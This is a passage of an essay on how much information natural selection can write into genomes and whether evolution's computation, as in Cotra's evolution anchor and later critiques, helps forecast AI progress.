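$$C = \sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g.$$

Suppose half the population can expect 20% more offspring than average and the other half 20% fewer. Then

$$C = 0.5 \times 1.2 \times \log_2 1.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times \log_2 0.8 \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}.$$

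Every new generation of $N$ individuals involves $kN$ choices of a parent, where $k$ is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. Selection biases each choice by $C$ bits, so on average the information gained in a generation is at most

$$\Delta D \le kNC.$$

For humans, Hledík and colleagues use a breeding population of 10,000, which gives $2 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.03 = 600$ bits per generation. Over a million generations, the total is 600 million bits, or about 10% of the genome's capacity. They think evolution is unlikely to have reached this total, because some selection was probably strong and inefficient, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

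The same formula gives a limit for the period since humans and chimpanzees separated. Six million years, at 25 years a generation, is 240,000 generations, so selection could have contributed at most 144 million bits. That is slightly more than the 125 million bits Nielsen allowed for the brain, but this total has to cover every other human trait as well.

Earlier theories put the limit at $C$ itself, without the factor of $kN$. With the same $C$, that limit would be only 7,200 bits in that time, less than our low estimate of 10,000 bits for a thousand lines of code. Hledík and colleagues show that the stricter limit came from assuming strong selection on each site. Strong selection mostly makes a mutation spread faster, which adds nothing to the final genome. Weak selection on many sites at once can add far more information for the same differences in fitness.

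At 10,000 individuals per generation, those 240,000 generations include 2.4 billion individuals. If evolution came anywhere near the limit, the number of individuals it needed grew roughly in proportion to the information gained, instead of doubling with each extra bit as it would in a blind search. This is possible only if most of the bits improve fitness a little on their own or in small groups.

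MacKay (2002) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model in a draft textbook chapter on the evolution of sex. In this model, a genome has $G$ bits and its fitness is the number of good ones. Parents differ at many positions, and mixing their genes produces some children with more good bits than either parent. If a fraction $f$ of the bits are good, a sexual population gains about

$$0.62\sqrt{f(1-f)G}$$

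good bits per generation. For a genome of 2,000 bits, half of them good, this is about 14. If the formula held throughout, the whole genome would be right after about 113 generations.

MacKay then made the bits interact, so that a pair added to fitness only if the two bits differed. Fitness rose more slowly, and at first sex was a disadvantage because it split up pairs that worked. MacKay concluded that evolution favours genomes whose parts contribute separately to fitness. This is a kind of simplicity that makes genomes easier to improve, but the pressure towards it does not favour short programs.

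The number of bits selection has written into a genome also differs from program length. A stretch of DNA that accumulated by chance may take many bits to describe even if selection has had no effect on it. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) rejects an earlier claim that the average Kolmogorov complexity of a population's genomes must roughly equal a statistical measure of their variety. The two can differ by any amount when a few genomes dominate the population, as tends to happen under selection. The paper adds that where genes interact strongly, the genomes of a population stuck near a local optimum may contain very little information about its environment.

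### Which bits matter for intelligence, and whether we are a fair sample

To estimate the length of evolution's algorithm for intelligence, we would need to know which part of the genome specifies it. Nielsen could only guess which part does. The 930 million bits under detectable selection would also include the instructions for livers and skin. Researchers can find genes whose loss impairs learning, but such a gene may only keep nerve cells alive.

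Even with a complete record, the boundary might be unclear. In the digital organism that Lenski and colleagues analysed, three of the 35 instructions needed for EQU were also essential for copying the genome. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 sites. Selection maintained 88 bits of information about the trait, but less than a tenth of a bit at each site. If intelligence is like this trait, the information for it may have no particular location in the genome.

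We also can't assume that human evolution is a typical case. Whether intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life or one in a billion billion, any observers will find that evolution produced them. We therefore can't infer from evolution's success on Earth alone how many attempts a success typically takes. Earth's history might have included a mutation so lucky that a computer repeating the same amount of evolution would almost certainly fail.

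This reasoning depends on a disputed view of how to treat our own existence as evidence. Some philosophers give more weight to hypotheses that predict more observers like us, so they count our existence as evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Biological evidence cannot settle this dispute.

Other clever animals provide evidence with less of this bias. Octopuses and crows can solve new problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of these lineages could do so. Humans could have existed without either, so their abilities are better evidence that some steps towards intelligence are not extremely rare. But they share our planet and our early ancestors, so they cannot show how likely the earlier steps were. Neither evolved the ability to build a technological civilisation.

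## Forecasts that assumed an amount of search, and what happened

Several forecasters have nevertheless used evolution's success to judge how hard it will be to build human-level AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) set out the reasoning in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and call it the argument from problem difficulty. According to this argument, evolution produced human intelligence, so producing intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that it takes no extraordinary luck. If that is so, it is not extremely difficult for engineers either, and they will probably succeed before long. The argument implies that workable algorithms cannot be too rare or too hard to reach, because a process with no foresight found one.

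Evolution must have reached its algorithms in small steps, because it had far too few tries to find them by blind search. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. The larger figure is about $2^{133}$, so a blind search of that size could find a program of about 133 bits, or about 17 typed characters.

The claim that evolution needed no extraordinary luck is open to the selection effect described earlier. Inferring from evolution's success that engineers can succeed too is a separate difficulty, because we cannot learn from biology how good engineers are. Evolution's success would add nothing to the case if engineers could solve problems that evolution cannot, and it would be no reason for optimism if they were much worse than evolution at this kind of search.

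Another version of the argument relies on computers rerunning evolution instead of on clever engineers. Shulman and Bostrom start from $10^{19}$ insects with $10^5$ neurons each, then multiply by ten to cover other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons alive at a time. They calculate that a computer would need between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second to simulate a billion years of this in one year, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. With the simplest neuron models they list, the lower end would be nearer $10^{34}$. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed $10^{16}$ operations per second.

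An engineer trying to produce intelligence would not need to repeat much of what evolution did, such as selecting for resistance to parasites and continually producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom thought that skipping this work might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 orders would have brought most of their range of estimates within reach of a 2012 supercomputer. With a reduction of 5, even the lowest estimate would have been about 67 years away at the rate of progress they assumed.

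### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, turned this kind of estimate into a forecast in a 2020 report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody could afford it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the forecast gave a 10% chance of such a model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

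Cotra combined six estimates based on biology. The evolution anchor, which counts the computation in nervous systems in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), is the upper limit. Sempere's *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) reproduces the derivation.

Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to $10^{16}$ seconds. For most of that time the typical ancestor was tiny, so Cotra uses nematode worms as the model. Perhaps $10^{21}$ of them are alive at any moment, and each performs about $10^4$ FLOP per second. Together they perform $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, and the total is

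$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each would together perform nearly as much computation as the worms, but for most of this history there were few people or none.

The anchor measures search by the computation needed to score the candidates, which means running every nervous system for its whole life, rather than by the number of genomes evolution tried. Cotra assumed that human designs and training methods would be about as efficient as natural selection, and gave the anchor a weight of only 10%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) incorrectly gives the figure as $10^{45}$, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

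### Attempts to correct the figure

Sempere objects that the total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its network, and a rerun of evolution would have to compute what each animal sees and touches. Sempere does not know how large the correction should be, but offers the computer game Minecraft and current simulations of the atmosphere as examples of how much computation a simulated world takes.

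Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated how much computation simulating the environment would add to the estimate of $10^{41}$ FLOP. Running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years takes about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, and running the atmospheric simulation takes $4 \times 10^{29}$, so neither noticeably changes the total. However, a single such world would have to serve $10^{21}$ animals at once, which leaves less than a millionth of a FLOP per second for each animal's surroundings. If those surroundings needed as much computation as the animal's neurons, the total would double. If they needed a million times as much, it would be $10^{47}$. A blogger called Meandering Moose considered the extreme case of simulating every atom, which Ahuja and Schmidt estimated would take $10^{60}$ FLOP.

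Ege Erdil avoided counting animals and started from the energy available to the whole Earth, about $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, this energy budget would allow about $10^{47}$ erasures a year. Erdil then reduced the figure in four steps:

- by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because one FLOP takes many erasures
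- by 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems are far less efficient than the limit
- by 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy did nothing for evolution
- by 100, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3.

Together these steps leave between $10^{34}$ and $10^{37}$ FLOP a year. Erdil settled on $10^{36}$, or $10^{45}$ over a billion years.

Ahuja and Schmidt kept the energy approach but replaced the theoretical limit with measured efficiencies. The total is $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP if living things turn energy into computation as efficiently as the human body does, and $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP if they match the human brain. Ahuja and Schmidt treat both figures as upper limits because they expect most organisms to be less efficient than humans.

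These totals are close to Cotra's, which is some reassurance about how much computation nervous systems did, but not evidence that anyone would need to do the same amount. Erdil thought that allowing for Earth possibly having been lucky could raise the estimate by as much as six orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn thought evolution was such an inefficient method that the evolution anchor deserved a weight of 3%.

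### What the brain's complexity is evidence of

The anchor would matter most if engineers had to repeat evolution's search. People who believe this often point to the brain's complexity, which Kokotajlo considers a bad reason. Kokotajlo points out that large brains and long childhoods have drawbacks, and that evolution can find clever modules with almost no extra search because it is already trying out variants on millions of individuals. Evolved designs also tend to stay mysterious after machines can do the same job. For example, engineers can build aeroplanes but still lack a complete theory of flapping flight.

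An engineer can often avoid an intricate design by using more of some basic resource. In the earlier example of flight, that resource was engine power for a given weight. Kokotajlo guessed the link with bird muscle before seeing any figures, and a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected data on historical engines that confirmed it. On this account, powered flight came in the decade it did because engines had improved enough, and the Wright brothers' insights and experiments explain why they were the first to achieve it.

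With engines a hundred times as powerful, even a crude frame with rotors at the corners would fly, so a designer would have many more workable designs to find. In the earlier formula for blind search, $2^L/M$, extra power increases $M$, the number of candidates that work, which shortens the search without making any particular design simpler. More power does not fix a design that is simply wrong, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, which would have failed with any engine.

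The engine data are incomplete, and some of the steam entries include the weight of a whole locomotive. Flight may also be an unusually favourable example. Kokotajlo accepts that a sceptic could still win the argument by showing that AI needs some feature of the brain that engineers will not soon reproduce. The feature Kokotajlo takes most seriously is the ability to learn from little data, since neural networks need far more examples than people do. Language models have become widely useful despite this weakness because people had already written an enormous amount of text. The weakness could still matter for tasks with few examples.

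Byrnes objects to the anchor for a different reason. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues that people will write the learning algorithm themselves, so nobody will run the search that the anchor measures. In this view, programmers take the place of evolution, their code corresponds to the genome, and training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning.

Byrnes supports this by arguing that automated search suits algorithms that run quickly but are too complicated for anyone to write. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second and has to contain details such as the shapes of trucks. Learning algorithms are the opposite, because testing one can take weeks on a large cluster, but it works by a few general principles, such as expecting patterns to recur. Byrnes adds that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm,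 and that GPT-3 was only a partial exception, because its later layers can use what its earlier layers computed from the input text.

The reinforcement learning rule that DeepMind found by automated search is now a clearer exception, although people designed the network that contained it. Language models have also made it harder to distinguish writing an algorithm from searching for one. The model behind Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, for instance, had learned from human mathematics and was not trying programs blindly. Byrnes may therefore be right that nobody will repeat evolution's search, even if people do not write the final algorithm.

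### Why biological computation may be the wrong measure

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole method. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is useless. Yudkowsky thinks comparing their computation is also useless, and comparing evolution's computation with that of a team of researchers is even more so.

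In Yudkowsky's view, the computation needed for AI falls as people learn more about how to build it, while the supply of computation rises until it meets the requirement. Yudkowsky argues that predicting when this will happen would take a graph of future knowledge and another of the computation required at each level of knowledge, and nobody has either. He gives the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs $10^{13}$ operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but nobody had built strong AI by then.

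Computation has predicted progress in AI far better than energy use could, which counts against this argument. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review finds that the relationship between training computation and performance has mostly held since 2020, with no change of method large enough to make the measurements meaningless. That supports forecasting from measurements of AI systems, but it gives little support to the biological figures. The review notes that the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours to days, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. It leaves open whether this was luck or the result of a good method.

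Yudkowsky also expected AI well before the 2050s, because either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones. According to the review, this reasoning has held up so far, with existing methods succeeding early.

### Sudden or gradual progress

An AI system's ability should rise gradually if it comes from thousands of separate improvements, since no single discovery contributes much. But if most of it comes from one compact algorithm, ability may barely rise until somebody finds that algorithm, and then may rise a great deal at once.

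Byrnes expects the second. *Foom & Doom 1* puts the interval between a new kind of AI seeming irrelevant and becoming superintelligent at two years at most, and possibly almost nothing. By contrast, the scenario *AI 2027* forecasts that crossing a similar gap will take millions of person-years of research. Byrnes compares the fast transition to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned without copying human games. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled person takes most of the work, and getting it far beyond that takes little more.

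Byrnes answers an objection associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Simple ideas sometimes take a long time to appear, as wheels on suitcases did. Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, to argue that a problem can remain unsolved after decades of effort even if its solution turns out to be elegant. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026. The delay fits Byrnes's point, but AI's role in the proof suggests that it can now speed up the search for such solutions. Byrnes had expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, in developing a new kind of AI.

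Christiano also objects that extra speed, size and copies could make up for a weak algorithm before it reached human level, which would spread the improvement over a longer period. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but stops it from quickly becoming superintelligent, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be.

A short algorithm causes a sudden rise in AI capability only if it also has a large coupling width, meaning that most of it has to be in place before it does anything useful. If half of it gives half the benefit, developers will improve their systems as they add each part. Byrnes's forecast of a sudden rise therefore requires both a short algorithm and a large coupling width. The brain's design fits into the genome, but that is evidence only that the algorithm is short.

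Some people see human history as a precedent for a sudden rise in capability, since people went from stone tools to rockets in a very short time by evolution's standards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that rise to culture. Nearly all of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genome once per generation. If culture preserves one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

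Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate, because developers put most of their computation into training one large model instead of training millions of small ones and deleting each after a single change to the design. Pope concludes that the human jump gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. AI could improve very fast if it contributed to AI research or sought out its own training data, Pope allows, but he expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

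Pope may be underestimating how much of what AI systems work out is still lost. A language model can work something out during a long task and lose it when the task ends, because using the model does not normally change its weights. A reliable way to keep and share those lessons would remove a bottleneck similar to the one culture removed, though nothing suggests the gain would be as large as Pope's factor of 100,000. The first of Pope's own exceptions has also become more pressing. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the best public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

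The history of language models gives some direct evidence on whether progress comes from many separate innovations. One influential estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations of that period from small models and found that they could account for less than a tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the improvement to innovations whose benefit grows with the amount of computation. Building larger models may therefore explain much of what looks like a long series of discoveries.

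Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor was ten times as great in the large models of 2025 as in the small models of 2018. A measurement would then show a further tenfold algorithmic gain over those years, even if nobody had improved the algorithm. Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the correct settings for it, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

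As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to more efficient use of the hardware, and 8 to better data. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600 and did not measure them separately.

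Byrnes takes this history as mild support for the view that developers soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. If so, a new kind of AI would not need thousands of person-years of refinement. But language models improved gradually, even though the transformer was an important single invention, because it took years to build enough hardware to benefit from it fully. A compact discovery leads to sudden improvement only if it needs little computation. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to need little, though nobody has yet built a system that demonstrates this.

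### The record since 2020

Astral Codex Ten's review compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened, using John Crox's report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model. The important quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate gives an increase of about 600 times and the second about 140,000 times.

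Most of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year, somewhat faster than forecast, while the efficiency of algorithms tripled each year instead of rising by about 30%. Cotra had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model, and had relied chiefly on a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not work on that goal directly. According to the review, measured progress can be ten times as fast on a hard task as on an easy one, where people have already made the obvious improvements.

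When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. So the forecast's error came mainly from its assumption about how quickly effective compute would grow, and less from its estimate of how much computation the task would need.

The figure for algorithms depends heavily on what is counted. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that "algorithmic progress" usually includes better training data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, when training after the main run is included. Byrnes's 30% for the learning algorithm alone is close to what Cotra forecast. Cotra may therefore have been nearly right about learning algorithms in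 the narrow sense, but wrong about how much data and scale contributed.

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Companies do not always publish such figures, so there may have been larger runs. The evolution anchor, $10^{41}$ FLOP, is about 200 trillion times as large. Epoch AI finds that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even at that rate, a single run would not reach the anchor until the mid-2040s.

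This comparison is slightly unfair to Cotra, whose estimates assumed 2020 algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's run would be equivalent to about $10^{29}$ FLOP using 2020 algorithms, which still leaves a gap of a factor of nearly a trillion.

Meanwhile, models have become able to do long, skilled work. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software and have answers that can be checked, so the figure doesn't mean that a model can do any 27-hour job.

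Astral Codex Ten's review cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI would begin seriously improving itself at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. If METR's trend continued, models would reach 160 hours, about a month of working time, in roughly nine months. The review warns that the guess may correspond to a different number on METR's scale.

Training computation alone does not explain the improvement. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models, even though it had learned from more data than any earlier model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training. A forecast based only on the size of the largest training run would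 have missed much of the progress since 2025.

The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that a computer would need to do as much computation as evolution did before it could do a day of skilled programming. It doesn't refute Cotra, who treated that amount as an upper limit and gave most weight to smaller estimates.

### What the training runs inherited from people

The count of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP leaves out the work that went into the training data. Language models learn first by predicting human text, which contains facts, methods and arguments that people took thousands of years to find. Under the conservation law discussed earlier, structure in the data can replace search, although the law sets a limit only for the worst case.

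Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one among themselves. A language model trained from random weights on data with no grammatical language in it would not invent one. People evidently have something in their learning algorithm, or in the way they live together, that language models get from text instead.

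We can roughly estimate the computation behind this inheritance using Cotra's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a human brain. Suppose a model learns from ten trillion words, and people wrote them at 1,000 words an hour. The writing took ten billion hours, during which the writers' brains performed about $4 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 30 years each, their brains performed about $10^{35}$ FLOP in total.

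| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 in 2020 | about $10^{23}$ |
| Training Grok 4, the largest known run | about $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Human brains while writing ten trillion words | about $4 \times 10^{28}$ |
| All human brains so far | about $10^{35}$ |
| Nervous systems over evolutionary history | about $10^{41}$ |

On these assumptions, writing the text took about 70 times as much computation as the largest known training run, not counting the years the writers spent learning what to write. The useful amount is smaller, because much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with writing. But evolution produced the writers' brains, so the total computation needed to produce a language model's abilities from nothing also includes an unknown part of the $10^{41}$.

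Counting only the training run also leaves out the search that developers did beforehand. Transformer reports that companies use a lot of computation on experiments to find the best way to train a model before a large run. Pope doubted that OpenAI's experiments for GPT-4 together used as much computation as the final run. If that is typical, counting such experiments would at most double the total, which is negligible beside a gap of 14 powers of ten.

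Human text doesn't set a fixed limit on what a model can do. Byrnes thought it unclear how language models could go much beyond existing human knowledge, but the 3-SAT algorithm was new to everyone. In mathematics and programming, a model can do some of its own searching by trying many ideas and having a computer check them. It still starts with the concepts and notation that people developed.

AlphaZero reached superhuman ability in chess and Go without copying human examples, but people supplied the rules, and a computer can score a game almost instantly. Nobody has trained a system to a comparable level of general ability without data that people produced. Until somebody does, we cannot compare $10^{41}$ FLOP with a measured amount of compute for finding intelligence from scratch.
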